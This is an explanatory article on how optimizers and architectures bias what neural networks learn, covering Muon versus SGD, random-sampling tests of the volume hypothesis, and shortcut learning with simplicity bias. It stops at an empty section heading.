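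The optimizer determines how λ affects learning. Jiang and colleagues studied methods that rescale the gradient using information about the curvature of the loss. One of them, Levenberg-Marquardt, changes a component's rate of learning from λ to λ/(λ + μ), where μ is a constant the user chooses. With μ = 0.01, the two components from before learn at rates of 0.99 and 0.5. At t = 5, the first has 0.7% of its error left and the second has 8%, compared with 95% for the second without the rescaling. In an experiment on a sum of three waves, a related method called Gauss-Newton reduced the error at nearly the same rate across the first ten frequencies.

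Learning everything evenly did not improve generalization. On modular addition, a transformer trained with a version of Gauss-Newton reached 45% accuracy on held-out examples, compared with 100% for Adam. Switching to Adam partway through training raised its accuracy to 100%. Jiang and colleagues think curvature-based methods keep a network close to the regime where the kernel approximation holds, and that it must leave that regime to learn useful features.

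### Learning in stages

In the chain of weights, λ changes as the weights grow, which the kernel approximation leaves out. A deep linear network is a simple case where this happens. It has several layers but no activation functions, so it can compute only linear functions, but it learns them differently than a single layer does.

Any linear function is a sum of separate parts, each of which detects one direction in the input and produces one direction in the output. The strength of a part is called its singular value. Suppose the target has parts with strengths sₖ, and a two-layer network has so far learned each part to strength σₖ. Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath (2026), in *To Use or not to Use Muon*, set out the theory for inputs that are uncorrelated and equally variable, and for tiny starting weights that line up with the target's parts. Under gradient descent,

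dσₖ/dt = 2σₖ(sₖ − σₖ)

The factor σₖ appears because the gradient for each layer includes the other layer's weights. A part that is still tiny gets a tiny gradient and grows slowly at first, while stronger parts speed up sooner. The network therefore learns one part at a time, with pauses when the loss hardly changes. During a pause, the parameters are near a saddle point, where the gradient is almost zero although the loss could still fall.

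Muon, a newer optimizer, removes this order. It treats each layer's weights as a matrix and adjusts every update so that all its parts have the same strength. An update with parts of strength 10 and 0.1 becomes one with both at 1. Engineers adopted Muon because it trains quickly, and DeepSeek used it for its V4 language model. In a simplified version without momentum (the running average of past gradients), each part of the two-layer network grows as t² until it reaches its target:

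σₖ = min(t², sₖ)

The table shows both rules for a target with one part of strength 4 and one of strength 1. Gradient descent starts with both parts at 0.001. The two optimizers' units of time are not comparable, so the order in which each learns the parts matters more than the speed.

| Time | Gradient descent, strong part | Gradient descent, weak part | Simplified Muon, strong part | Simplified Muon, weak part |
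|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.003 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 1.71 | 0.007 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 4.00 | 0.05 | 4 | 1 |
| 5 | 4.00 | 0.96 | 4 | 1 |

At time 2, gradient descent has learned the strong part almost completely and the weak part hardly at all. Simplified Muon learns both at the same speed and finishes the weak one first. Both methods end at the same function here because the data determine it. The order of learning can affect the final function only if the data don't fully determine that function or training stops early.

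### Digits with a revealing pixel

Dragutinović and colleagues next tried an ambiguous task. They added one bright pixel to each picture of a handwritten digit, in a position that depended on the digit, so a network could classify every training picture correctly from either the digit's shape or the pixel's position. In the cat and dog example, the red pixel was the same in every image, so a network couldn't use it to tell cats from dogs. They trained a small convolutional network with Muon and with stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which estimates the gradient from a small batch of examples at each step.

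To see which clue a network relied on, the researchers moved the pixel to the position for a different digit. By the end of training, the SGD network followed the shape more often and the Muon network followed the pixel more often. The SGD network had also relied on the shape alone for longer. A simple classifier could read either clue from the last hidden layer of both networks, so both clues were present in each, and the optimizer had changed how much each clue influenced the answer.

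The result reversed as the pixel got brighter. With a dim pixel in training, SGD reached the higher peak accuracy on digits without the pixel, and with a bright one, Muon did. The theory of stages gives a natural explanation. SGD first learns whichever clue is stronger, which helps when that is the digit's shape and hurts when it is the pixel. Muon learns both together. These comparisons use each network's peak accuracy during training, measured on pictures unlike the training data. A developer without such pictures would not know when to stop training.

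The reversal also helps to explain an earlier disagreement. Vasudeva and colleagues argue that SGD tends to learn simple rules while Adam learns a richer set of features. They prove this for a two-layer ReLU network that classifies points in a plane. One class forms a cluster on the left, and the other forms two clusters on the right, one high and one low. The best boundary is bent, but gradient descent learns a straight one that uses only the horizontal position, because that is the stronger clue and dominates the gradient. A simplified Adam without momentum uses only the signs of the gradient, which gives the vertical position equal influence, so it learns a bent boundary. The proof assumes unlimited data, fixed output weights and a simpler loss than usual.

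They found the same pattern in networks trained on images. In one task, pictures of the digit 0 had a red patch in the corner, and pictures of 1 and 2 had a green one. After the researchers swapped the colors, accuracy was 86% with Adam and 66.6% with SGD. In another task, each picture had a handwritten digit above a photo of a car or truck. The vehicle always matched the label, and the digit matched it in 95% of training pictures. Accuracy on the worst of the four combinations of digit and vehicle was 14% with Adam and below 1% with SGD. Retraining only the last layer on balanced data raised these to 85% and 71%, so even the SGD network had learned much more about vehicles than its original accuracy indicated.

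In these tasks the misleading clue was the easy one, as it was with the bright pixel. With a dim pixel, Dragutinović and colleagues found that SGD could beat both Adam and Muon. Neither group claims that one optimizer is always better, and their results are consistent if the relative strength of the clues determines which optimizer does well.

### Combinations missing from training

Learning everything at once can also keep a network from finding a single solution to several equivalent tasks. Dragutinović and colleagues tested this with seven input sources and seven output channels. Each source had its own code for the numbers 1 to 4, and every channel had to produce the same four outputs for them. All the signals passed through one shared layer. Each source was paired with only two of the channels during training, which covered 14 of the 49 possible pairs.

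A network trained with SGD and one trained with simplified Muon both fitted the training pairs almost perfectly, but only the SGD network gave the right outputs on the 35 unseen pairs. It had learned one general translation, and its shared layer used only about four directions, as many as the task needs. The Muon network had in effect memorized each training pair, using many more directions.

Under SGD, a shared solution grows faster than a solution that serves only one training pair, because every pair contributes to the shared solution's gradient. Simplified Muon removes that advantage by giving every part of the update the same strength.

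They found a similar difference with full Muon in a two-layer transformer trained to count around a circle of eight numbers in steps of 1, 2, 3, −1 and −3. The network trained with SGD could then also count in steps of −2, which it had never seen, while the Muon network did badly and the Adam network failed. When the researchers used a variant of Adam that updated only a few of the transformer's weights at a time, to imitate the stages of SGD, the transformer did better on the unseen step, though the result depended heavily on the learning rate (the size of the optimizer's updates). This supports the idea that the order of learning matters.

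It is much less clear that large language models behave this way. SGD's advantage on the counting task disappeared when the researchers added layer normalization, added the usual layers between attention layers, or switched to cross-entropy loss. Large language models normally use all three. The experiments were also tiny, each taking only minutes on one graphics processor.

Other work favors Muon. *How the Optimizer Shapes Learned Solutions in Equivariant Neural Networks* (Stupariu and Manolache, 2026) compared it with Adam on recognizing three-dimensional shapes, after tuning each optimizer's settings separately. Muon was more accurate for all three architectures tested. For an architecture with built-in rotational symmetry, accuracy rose from 76.9% with Adam to 82.1% with Muon on ordinary shapes, and from 65.8% to 70.1% on corrupted ones. Results on molecules were mixed, and Muon did worse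 on one dataset. The shape-recognition networks trained with Muon also spread their weights over more directions. This accompanied memorization in the task with seven sources but better accuracy here, so it is not in itself a sign of poor generalization.

### Equal errors but different forecasts

Many of these comparisons involve differences in accuracy, which leaves open whether the optimizer still matters when accuracy is nearly equal. Cortesi, Crippa and colleagues (2026) examined such a case in *Same Error, Different Function*, using networks that predicted how much the share prices of large American companies would vary the next day. The researchers combined four architectures with SGD, Adam and Muon, and tested each combination on 564,795 held-out observations. The task is noisy, and average errors on a normalized scale ranged only from 0.575 to 0.591. A simple linear forecast with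 hand-chosen inputs did slightly better than all the networks.

To separate the optimizer's effect from chance, the researchers trained networks with different optimizers from the same starting weights, on the same data in the same order. In eleven of twelve comparisons, switching the optimizer changed the predictions 1.3 to 7.8 times as much as rerunning either optimizer with different random choices. The exception was Adam against Muon in a transformer, where the two changes were about equal. Predictions from different optimizers differed by 5% to 17% of the typical forecast error, but the sizes of their errors differed by less than 0.7% of it.

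Differences of this size can matter in practice. Two networks of the same architecture produced investment portfolios with almost the same return relative to risk, but one required trading 16.3% of the portfolio each day and the other 10.5%. These figures include the years used for training. The researchers also tuned the learning rate and other settings separately for each optimizer, so the comparison is between whole training recipes.

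One of those settings, the step size, can limit where gradient descent ends up. Along a direction where the loss has curvature c, a step of size η multiplies the distance from the minimum by 1 − ηc. If ηc is greater than 2, each step overshoots the minimum by more than the last. With η = 0.1, gradient descent therefore can't settle where the curvature is above 20. To look for such a limit, Cortesi and colleagues trained a network with SGD and cut the step size to a tenth partway through. The largest curvature rose from about 29 to 85, and the training loss kept falling. The original step size had kept the network out of more steeply curved regions, and the network had not been at a minimum when the step size was cut.

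### Choosing an optimizer for its bias

Pascanu, Lyle and colleagues (2025) argue in *Optimizers Qualitatively Alter Solutions And We Should Leverage This* that researchers judge optimizers too much by speed and should design some for the kind of solution they find. They add that the optimizer limits which functions a network can reach in practice, so knowing what an architecture can represent isn't enough. Their proposal matters most for large pretrained models, because developers adapting one can change the optimizer but usually not the architecture.

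In one of Pascanu and colleagues' examples, small networks learned three scrambled versions of the digit task in turn. Those trained with Shampoo, an optimizer that accounts for how parameters affect one another's gradients, forgot less of the earlier versions than those trained with SGD or a variant of Adam. The Shampoo-trained networks' internal signals also occupied fewer dimensions, the opposite of what Stupariu and Manolache found with Muon. Pascanu and colleagues compare their examples to thought experiments, and the results don't yet provide a method for choosing an optimizer.

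They also suggest that in a convex problem, where the loss has no separate valleys, the optimizer affects only the speed of training. That is true if there is a single best solution. The model with two weights is convex, but its loss is zero along a whole line, and the optimizer determines where on that line training ends.

### How far the theorems reach

The minimum-norm result is exact only for linear models. The kernel approximation extends it to very wide networks whose parameters stay close to their starting values. Networks learn new features outside that regime, where Jiang and colleagues describe convergence as largely an open question. Ghosh and colleagues used the approximation only as a guide. It suggests that Adam should weaken the preference for smooth functions, but they used Adam almost throughout and still got smooth functions.

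The margin results extend to networks in which multiplying every parameter by the same number multiplies the output by a fixed power of that number. Vasudeva and colleagues report that gradient descent on such networks approaches a point that satisfies the standard conditions for a maximum margin. There may be many such points, and the theorem doesn't determine which one a given run will approach. It applies very late in training, after the network already fits the data, and doesn't connect the margin to the features the network uses. Results for adaptive optimizers vary. According to a 2021 theorem, a close relative of Adam approaches the same kind of margin as gradient descent, unlike Adam in the linear case.

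So for modern networks the theorems are mostly useful for deciding what to test, and the evidence that the optimizer matters comes from experiments that vary it while holding the data and architecture fixed. Those experiments measure only how optimizers differ. SGD, Adam and Muon all follow gradients from a random starting point, so comparing them would not reveal a bias they share. Finding one requires a comparison with networks that fit the same data without following gradients.

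## Architecture or optimizer: the random sampling experiments

The simplest way to fit data without following gradients is guess-and-check. A researcher draws all of a network's parameters at random, keeps the network only if it labels every training example correctly, and repeats until they have enough networks. If these networks generalize as well as trained ones, the architecture's prior over functions is enough to explain why networks generalize. If trained networks generalize better, the optimizer must also contribute.

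Guess-and-check is practical only for small training sets. With two classes, random labels match all n training examples with probability 1/2ⁿ, which is about one in 4.3 billion for 32 examples. At a million guesses per second, one success would take a little over an hour on average. With 64 examples, it would take almost 600,000 years. The odds for real networks differ from this baseline, but the number of guesses needed still rises exponentially with the number of examples, so these experiments have used no more than a few dozen.

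### A million training runs

Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020), in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, used an approximation in place of real guesses to save computation. They trained a fully connected network a million times, from different random starting weights, to tell even from odd digits using 10,000 handwritten examples. Each time, they recorded how it labeled 100 test images. For comparison, they drew a million samples from a Gaussian process, a statistical model that random networks match exactly when their layers are infinitely wide.

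There are 2¹⁰⁰ ways to label 100 images, or about 10³⁰. The same few tens of labelings accounted for 90% of the results under both methods. The 913 labelings that both methods produced covered 97.7% of the SGD runs and 99.96% of the random samples. Average test error was 1.88% for SGD and 1.61% for random sampling, so SGD gave no advantage. The match was also good for several other optimizers, for convolutional networks and for an LSTM. Mingard and colleagues conclude that SGD behaves roughly like a Bayesian sampler, reaching each function about as often as random sampling would, and that the choice of optimizer makes only a second-order difference.

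Another finding makes the agreement between the two methods less surprising. The chance that a network got several particular images wrong was close to the product of the chances for each image separately. Since both methods labeled about 98% of the images correctly, they may agree mostly because the same few images were hard for both. A "function" in this experiment is also only a list of labels for 100 images from the training source. If all 100 images had a red pixel in the corner, the sound rule and the reversing rule would give the same labels and count as one function.

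### The dispute over starting weights

In *Loss Landscapes Are All You Need*, Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2023) tested guess-and-check and other methods that don't use gradients. They reported that generalization did not depend strongly on the optimizer and proposed the volume hypothesis, which is that parameter settings that generalize well make up most of the volume of settings that fit the training data. If so, almost any method that finds a fit would be likely to find one that generalizes well.

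Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, traced this result to the starting weights. They used 16 images of the digits 0 and 7 and produced 2,000 small convolutional networks with each method. When they drew each weight uniformly from the range −1 to 1, as Chiang and colleagues had, average test accuracy was 83.6% for SGD and 82.8% for guess-and-check. Such large weights produce large output scores, so the loss is close to zero as soon as the network labels the training images correctly. The gradients then become tiny, and SGD almost stops while its decision boundary is still close to the training images.

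With the smaller starting weights that engineers normally use, SGD reached 96.3%. Guess-and-check did not improve, because multiplying all the weights in a ReLU layer by the same positive number never changes which class gets the higher score.

Peleg and Hein also started SGD from networks that guess-and-check had found. These networks already labeled all 16 training images correctly, but further training improved almost all of them on the test images. For training sets this small, the result is strong evidence against the volume hypothesis, because SGD reliably reaches good solutions even though they take up little of the parameter space.

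They then varied the networks' width and depth. Wider networks generalized better when trained with SGD but about the same with guess-and-check, so they attribute the benefit of width to the optimizer. Deeper networks generalized worse with guess-and-check, and either worse or about the same with SGD, so they attribute the harm to the architecture. They do not claim that depth is harmful in general, since their largest training sets had 32 images of digits or 24 color photos.

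### Support from larger training sets

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *High-entropy Advantage in Neural Networks' Generalizability*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They adapted methods that physicists use to simulate molecules to estimate how much of the parameter space corresponds to each combination of training loss and test performance. Their training sets included 250 handwritten digits, 730 house prices and 2,500 color photos. At low training loss, the largest share of the space generally contained networks that performed at least as well on test data as those trained with SGD. The advantage faded in very wide networks, with layers of 1,000 neurons.

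A follow-up from the same group, *Is Grokking a Computational Glass Relaxation?*, reports that typical random fits have a larger advantage over trained networks in grokking, where a network generalizes only long after it has fitted its training data. It suggests that gradient-based optimizers can settle too quickly and get trapped in solutions that generalize badly.

The effect of width has some theoretical support. In *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?*, Alexander, Slutzky and colleagues (2025) studied matrix factorization, a simplified setting where the "network" is a product of weight matrices, with or without activation functions. They prove that guess-and-check generalizes worse as width grows, and they describe this as the first standard case in which it is provably inferior to gradient descent. They also prove that guess-and-check generalizes better as depth grows,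 whereas Peleg and Hein found that depth hurt it. These results don't contradict each other because they concern different systems, but neither gives a rule for networks in general.

### Counting networks by accuracy

Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, suspected that the experiments disagreed because their training sets differed in size. They studied binary networks, in which every weight is either 1 or −1, so the number of possible weight settings is finite. The smallest network had 75,958 weights and therefore 2⁷⁵⁹⁵⁸ settings. They wanted to know g(A, Q), the number of settings with training accuracy A and test accuracy Q.

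Nobody can check that many networks, so they estimated g with the Wang–Landau algorithm, a method from statistical physics. It takes a random walk through the possible networks:

1. Start with the same estimate of g for every pair (A, Q), and set a correction factor f to about 2.718.
2. Flip a few randomly chosen weights, usually between three and nine, and measure the new network's accuracies, A′ and Q′.
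3. Move to the new network with probability g(A, Q)/g(A′, Q′), or with certainty if this ratio is above 1. For example, if the current estimates are 1,000 for the old pair and 4,000 for the new one, accept the move one time in four.
4. Multiply the estimate for the pair where the walk now stands by f, and record a visit to that pair.
5. When the walk has visited all pairs about equally often, replace f with its square root, clear the record of visits and continue. Stop when f is almost exactly 1.

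The rule in the third step steers the walk away from pairs it has already found to be common, so it also reaches rare ones that guess-and-check would almost never find. Only the ratios between estimates matter. If those were correct, a pair with four times as many networks would come up four times as often but be accepted a quarter as often. The walk would then visit both pairs equally, so even visits indicate good estimates.

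To save time, Pakman and colleagues counted only networks with at most five training errors and a test accuracy within a limited range around the peak of g. The runs for 300 and 600 examples still took between 274 and 645 hours each. Among the networks with no training errors, they found the test accuracy at which g was largest. Nearly all of these networks have a test accuracy close to that value, so guess-and-check would almost certainly find a network with about that accuracy.

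They compared it with networks trained by gradient descent on the whole training set (GD) or on small batches (SGD), both using Adam's update rule. The "deeper" network has an extra convolutional layer, and the "wider" one has twice as many neurons in its hidden layer. The table gives test accuracy in percent for ten kinds of digit and ten kinds of clothing.

| Training images | Network | Digits, random | Digits, GD | Digits, SGD | Clothing, random | Clothing, GD | Clothing, SGD |
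|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | Base | 28.5 | 58.7 | 55.9 | 31.7 | 58.8 | 56.3 |
| 30 | Deeper | 29.5 | 55.2 | 46.2 | 32.4 | 53.6 | 49.9 |
| 30 | Wider | 30.9 | 59.5 | 58.0 | 33.4 | 61.2 | 59.0 |
| 300 | Base | 66.6 | 83.2 | 78.3 | 62.1 | 76.5 | 69.4 |
| 300 | Deeper | 70.5 | 78.8 | 77.0 | 61.5 | 72.8 | 67.6 |
| 300 | Wider | 68.7 | 84.1 | 83.6 | 62.0 | 77.5 | 76.9 |
| 600 | Base | 75.0 | 88.5 | 81.7 | 67.3 | 76.4 | 75.7 |
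| 600 | Deeper | 72.9 | 85.5 | 80.0 | 65.6 | 71.0 | 72.4 |
| 600 | Wider | 77.1 | 89.0 | 87.3 | 68.1 | 79.6 | 79.8 |

Training beat random sampling in every case, by 16.7 to 30.2 percentage points with 30 training images and by 5.4 to 13.5 points with 600. All twelve leads shrank between 30 and 300 images, but four grew between 300 and 600. For the deeper network on digits, GD's lead rose from 8.3 to 12.6 points and SGD's from 6.5 to 7.1. On clothing, SGD's lead rose from 7.3 to 8.4 points for the base network and from 6.1 to 6.8 for the deeper one. None of these increases is larger than the variation between training runs that Pakman and colleagues report, so they may be noise.

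Pakman and colleagues conclude that the optimizer's bias matters most when data are scarce and that the architecture's relative contribution grows with the data. But the accuracy gap between training and random sampling shrinks partly because both approach 100%. The two can also be compared by the share of random sampling's errors that training removes. For the base network on digits, GD removed 42% of the errors with 30 images and 54% with 600. On clothing, the share fell from 40% to 28%. The share also rose on digits and fell on clothing for the other two networks. The clothing results therefore support the conclusion on either measure, while the digit results for GD support it only when the gap is measured in percentage points.

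Training-set size also can't explain the whole disagreement. Yang and colleagues found that typical solutions did about as well as SGD with only 250 digits, while the binary networks still trailed by at least 6.5 points with 300. They also found the effect with 40 training points from a spiral in the plane. Forty points may cover a plane curve well but be very few for images with hundreds of pixels, so the number of examples probably matters only relative to the difficulty of the task. The networks also differ, since ordinary weights, unlike binary ones, can take any value.

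### The space around a trained network

Counting every network that fits the training data is impossible for a language model, but researchers can estimate the volume of parameter space around one trained network where the outputs stay nearly the same. In *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, Scherlis and Belrose (2025) start from the trained parameters and measure how far they can move in each of many random directions before the outputs change by more than a small threshold. If that distance is r and the network has N parameters, the volume is proportional to the average of r^N. With N in the millions, the longest distances largely determine this average, but random directions usually miss them. Scherlis and Belrose therefore sample more often in directions where the outputs change slowly.

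Researchers estimate that randomly drawn initial weights for Pythia 31M, a small language model, have about a 1 in 10^360,000,000 chance of giving nearly the same behavior as the trained model. They say it is unclear how close such estimates are to the truth. The method counts only networks that can be reached in a straight line from the trained parameters without the behavior changing much along the way, so it leaves out networks elsewhere in parameter space that compute the same function, such as those made by swapping neurons.

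Comparisons between networks are more informative than the totals. Scherlis and Belrose trained one image classifier normally and "poisoned" another by rewarding it for doing badly on a separate set of images while still fitting the training set. By the end of training, the poisoned network occupied a smaller volume, as the volume hypothesis predicts. They think training probably does not sample exactly in proportion to volume, and prefer a weaker version of the hypothesis in which the proportionality holds only between whole regions of low loss. They hope volume estimates will eventually help detect hidden unwanted behavior in models, but have not tested this.

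Solutions that generalize better can occupy a smaller volume. Fan, Sandlund and Ko (2025), in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize*, trained networks on different amounts of data and measured all their volumes using the loss on a small training set. Networks trained on all 60,000 digits also fit a 1% sample, and they generalize far better than networks trained on the sample alone. Yet they occupy much less of the space that fits the sample. With little data, good solutions exist but occupy too little volume to be found. Adding data shrinks nearly all the volumes, but those of poor solutions shrink faster. This agrees with Peleg and Hein's result for tiny training sets and suggests why random sampling improves with more data.

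Fan and colleagues also found exceptions. On modular arithmetic and a task with points arranged in a spiral, training sometimes found solutions with smaller volumes than those found by training on larger datasets. They suggest that many small regions with similar behavior may together have more volume than one large region. Measuring the volume around a single network would not reveal this.

### Equal accuracy and different rules

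These experiments show that neither the architecture nor the optimizer alone explains test accuracy. Random networks that fit a few hundred images do far better than chance on new ones, so generalization doesn't require gradients. But training can still improve accuracy a great deal, especially with little data. Pakman and colleagues treat the biases of the architecture and the optimizer as complementary. They regard volume as a consequence of simplicity bias and call it tautological or ill-defined as a basic explanation.

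We can conclude much less about inputs unlike the training data, because the test examples came from the same source as the training examples. If every cat and dog photo has a red pixel, the volume of accurate networks could consist mostly of networks that ignore the pixel, mostly of networks that follow the reversing rule, or of any mixture. SGD could also match random sampling in accuracy but favor a different rule.

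Some pixels were never lit in the digit images that Scherlis and Belrose used to compare behavior, so the weights attached to those pixels had no effect on any output they measured. The volume they count as "the same behavior" therefore includes networks that would respond differently if those pixels lit up. If a pixel is also dark in every training image, gradient descent and guess-and-check both leave its weights at their randomly drawn values. When a pixel is instead always red, gradient descent does change its weights, and may do so in a way that random sampling would not.

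The counting method could address this question directly because the test images don't have to resemble the training images. If Q were accuracy on photos with a yellow pixel, the same random walk would estimate how many of the networks that fit the training data follow each rule, and researchers could compare those numbers with what SGD learns.

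## When a preference for simple functions misleads

A preference for simple functions partly explains why networks do well on new inputs from the same source as their training data. It can do harm when a simple rule fits the training data but fails on inputs from other sources. For example, if the cows in the training photos usually stand on grass, a network may learn to detect the grass, which is probably easier to detect than the cows.

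*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) groups many failures of this kind as shortcuts, which are rules that work on the training distribution but are not the ones the designers intended. In one example, a network detected pneumonia well in X-rays from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to recognize the hospital, for example from a metal token on the scan, and could then guess fairly well from that hospital's pneumonia rate. Animals take shortcuts too, as when rats that seemed to navigate a maze by telling colors apart were found to be using the smell of the paint.

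### Stars and moons

Geirhos and colleagues trained a small fully connected network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. The stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons in the other two corners. The researchers sort the possible rules into nested sets, each inside the one before:

1. All rules, including useless ones such as "call it a star if any pixel is white", which fails because moons have white pixels too.
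2. Rules that fit the training data, including some that fail on any new picture.
3. Rules that also pass an in-distribution test. One can go by shape, by location, or by the number of white pixels, since the moons are smaller.
4. The intended rule, shape, which still works when the objects move or change size.

A shortcut is a rule that works on test data drawn from the same distribution as the training data but isn't the intended rule. In one experiment, a network learned to classify objects by their location, and its accuracy fell to chance when the researchers moved the objects. A convolutional network could not have learned this shortcut, because its design makes it ignore location.

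The scheme covers both kinds of failure that D'Amour and colleagues distinguish. A rule based on location fits the training pictures exactly as well as one based on shape, while a rule that uses surgical ink scores better than one that ignores it. But the nested sets don't explain why a network learns location rather than shape. Geirhos and colleagues suggest that shortcuts are easier to learn, but this explains little unless someone can measure how easy a rule is to learn before training the network.

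### Ignoring the better clue

Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, built a dataset in which a feature's simplicity can be measured by how few cuts are needed to separate the two classes. Each example had 50 features, and each feature predicted the label perfectly on its own. On the simple feature, one class had values from 0.1 to 1 and the other from −1 to −0.1, so a single cut separates them. On each of the other 49, the classes alternated in five separate bands, so a classifier needs four cuts.

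To find out which features a trained network used, the researchers shuffled a feature's values among the examples. This keeps the values realistic but breaks their link to the label. Shuffling the simple feature reduced the networks' accuracy to chance, while shuffling all the complex features at once made no difference, even when there were 249 of them. The networks could learn the complex features, since they reached 100% accuracy from the same number of examples when the simple feature was removed.

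In another version, the researchers blurred the simple feature in 10% of examples, so that it predicted the label only 95% of the time. The complex features, now with seven bands each, still predicted it perfectly. Fully connected networks still relied on the simple feature alone and got about 95% of test examples right, and an extensive search over SGD settings did not help. The preference for simplicity therefore reduced accuracy even in-distribution. The networks labeled more than 98% of the training examples correctly, more than the simple feature alone allows, so they had presumably memorized many of the blurred examples.

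Shah and colleagues also prove, for a network with one hidden layer and a simplified dataset, that gradient descent relies almost entirely on the simple feature. *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning* (2026) explains that the gradient keeps pushing the simple feature's weights in the same direction, while its push on the complex feature's weights fluctuates. For example, one class might always have the value 0 on a complex feature, while the other has −1 or 1 equally often. Raising that feature's weight then raises the score of half the second class and lowers the score of the other half, so the two effects roughly cancel at the start of training. The 2026 study reports a similar result for images that differ mainly in texture, where networks learned from a few low-frequency components although the high-frequency ones predicted the label better.

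Shah and colleagues then joined pictures of handwritten digits to photos of vehicles, with 0 always above a car and 1 above a truck. Four standard image networks relied on the digit alone, although one of them could reach 95.4% accuracy when the vehicles were the only useful information. Training several networks and combining their predictions did not help, because they all ignored the vehicle.

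Later work has weakened the claim that networks ignore complex features altogether. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, point out that the early demonstrations used partly artificial data because nobody had a general definition of a feature. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) revisits the digit-and-vehicle task and reports a method that generally finds networks that use the vehicle images.

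*When Data Imbalance Helps* (2026) adds that a network can stop relying on a shortcut if some training examples contradict it. With the usual loss, an example's pull on the network's output score is 1 − p, where p is the probability the network gives to the correct label. Suppose 990 examples agree with the shortcut and 10 contradict it. At first p is about 0.5 for every example, so the total pull is 495 from the first group and 5 from the second. Once the network has learned the shortcut, p might be 0.999 for the 990 and 0.001 for the 10. The totals are then about 1 and 10, so the exceptions dominate. This pushes the network to change, but doesn't ensure that it learns the better rule. The networks trained on the blurred feature had plenty of exceptions and apparently memorized them instead.

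### Predictive and available features

Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, described features by their predictivity and availability rather than as simple or complex. Predictivity is how reliably a feature indicates the label, and availability is how easily the network can extract it from the input. The researchers generated data from two hidden numbers, a "core" feature that indicated the correct label 90% of the time and a "shortcut" that was usually less reliable. They made the shortcut more available by multiplying it by a constant before mixing the two into the input.

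Because the two features were correlated, even the best possible classifier made some use of the shortcut. The researchers therefore defined shortcut bias as the network's reliance on the shortcut minus the best classifier's reliance on it. A network could prefer the shortcut to the core feature when the shortcut was right 85% of the time and was 64 times stronger in the input. Deeper networks had a larger bias. Networks with no activation function had little or none, but a single hidden layer with ReLU or tanh was enough to produce the bias.

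The linear networks were nearly unbiased because 3,200 overlapping examples determine the best straight boundary almost completely. In the earlier case, a single training example left two weights undetermined, so changing an input's units changed what gradient descent learned.

Hermann and colleagues also derive the bias from the kernel approximation. Let a be a feature's strength in the input and μ the distance of each class's average from the midpoint between the classes, so that a larger μ means a more reliable feature. A ReLU network is then more sensitive to whichever feature has the larger product

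a × μ

A feature that is right 90% of the time has a μ of about 1.28, and one that is right 85% of the time has a μ of about 1.04. By this formula, the network relies more on the less reliable feature once that feature is about 1.24 times as strong. The derivation assumes a very wide network and approximates its kernel, and the difference between the features appears only in the ninth derivative of the sensitivity measure. The derivation is therefore better evidence for the direction of the bias than for its size.

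The researchers tested the idea on photos of birds against land or water backgrounds. As the background became a better predictor of the type of bird, networks came to rely on it more than the best classifier would. This result alone would show only that something besides predictivity matters. When the researchers made the birds larger, removed patches of background or took away its color, accuracy rose on birds whose background didn't match their type. Availability therefore helps explain the networks' preferences rather than just naming them, at least where researchers can change it and predict the effect.

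### Learning the activation function

If the architecture supplies the preference for simplicity, changing the architecture should show where that preference helps. *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* does this by learning a new activation function for each dataset. The function is made of straight segments joining about 50 points with adjustable heights. An inner loop trains a network with the activation function fixed. An outer loop then adjusts the function to improve performance on examples the network didn't train on. Each round uses new starting weights and a different split of the data, so that the learned function will also work in later training runs.

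The researchers measured the complexity of a trained network by its total variation. They drew a straight line between two training inputs, evaluated the network at points x₁, x₂, … along it, and added up the changes in its output:

|f(x₂) − f(x₁)| + |f(x₃) − f(x₂)| + …

They then averaged over many such lines. An output that rises steadily from 0 to 1 has a total variation of 1, while one that rises from 0 to 1, falls back to 0 and rises to 1 again has a total variation of 3.

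Networks with learned activation functions classified images hardly any better than networks with ReLU on four standard image collections. When the search for a function started from ReLU, it ended close to GeLU, a widely used smooth variant. When it started from a flat line, it found wave-like functions that worked about equally well. This is good evidence that ReLU's bias suits image classification, although other biases suit it too.

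The result changed when the task was regression, where the network had to output the class as a single number, such as 7 for a picture of a seven, instead of a separate score for each class. The images and correct answers were the same, but ReLU networks did worse and learned activation functions clearly helped. More complex networks were also more accurate, which was not true for classification. The complexity of the function a task requires can therefore depend on how the developer encodes the answer.

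The third test used 16 spreadsheet-like datasets. Networks often do worse on such data than decision trees, which repeatedly split the data on one column at a time. A small change in an input, such as the day of the week, can change the answer abruptly. Learned activation functions closed the gap. Learning a separate function for each column worked best and sometimes beat the trees, producing sharp boundaries along single columns, much as trees do. The best level of complexity differed between datasets, and ReLU networks did quite well on some of them.

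To study shortcuts, the researchers used collages in which a digit and a photo both predicted the label. ReLU networks relied on the digit and did no better than chance from the photo alone. One learned activation function shifted networks toward the photo, and another shifted them toward the digit. The researchers conclude that SGD does not make shortcuts inevitable. But they learned each activation function using validation pictures in which only one of the two clues was informative, so the preference for one clue came from information outside the ambiguous training set. With enough training, the networks went back to relying mainly on the simpler clue, which suggests that the optimizer's path still matters.

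The last group consisted of arithmetic tasks known for grokking, or delayed generalization. On addition that wraps around at 27, networks with a learned activation function generalized about ten times faster than ReLU networks, and the delay almost disappeared. The functions learned for this kind of task resembled sine waves, which repeat as the sums do. A single activation function learned jointly for 22 arithmetic tasks averaged 61.5% accuracy, compared with 19.9% for ReLU. Some of the networks with learned functions got worse with further training, but the ReLU networks did not.

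Most of these gains came with more complex functions, so a preference for simplicity was probably part of the problem. Other factors contributed too, since networks of equal complexity differed in accuracy on one image dataset. The experiments used small, plain networks, and larger architectures may already weaken the preference in other ways.

### The agent that went right

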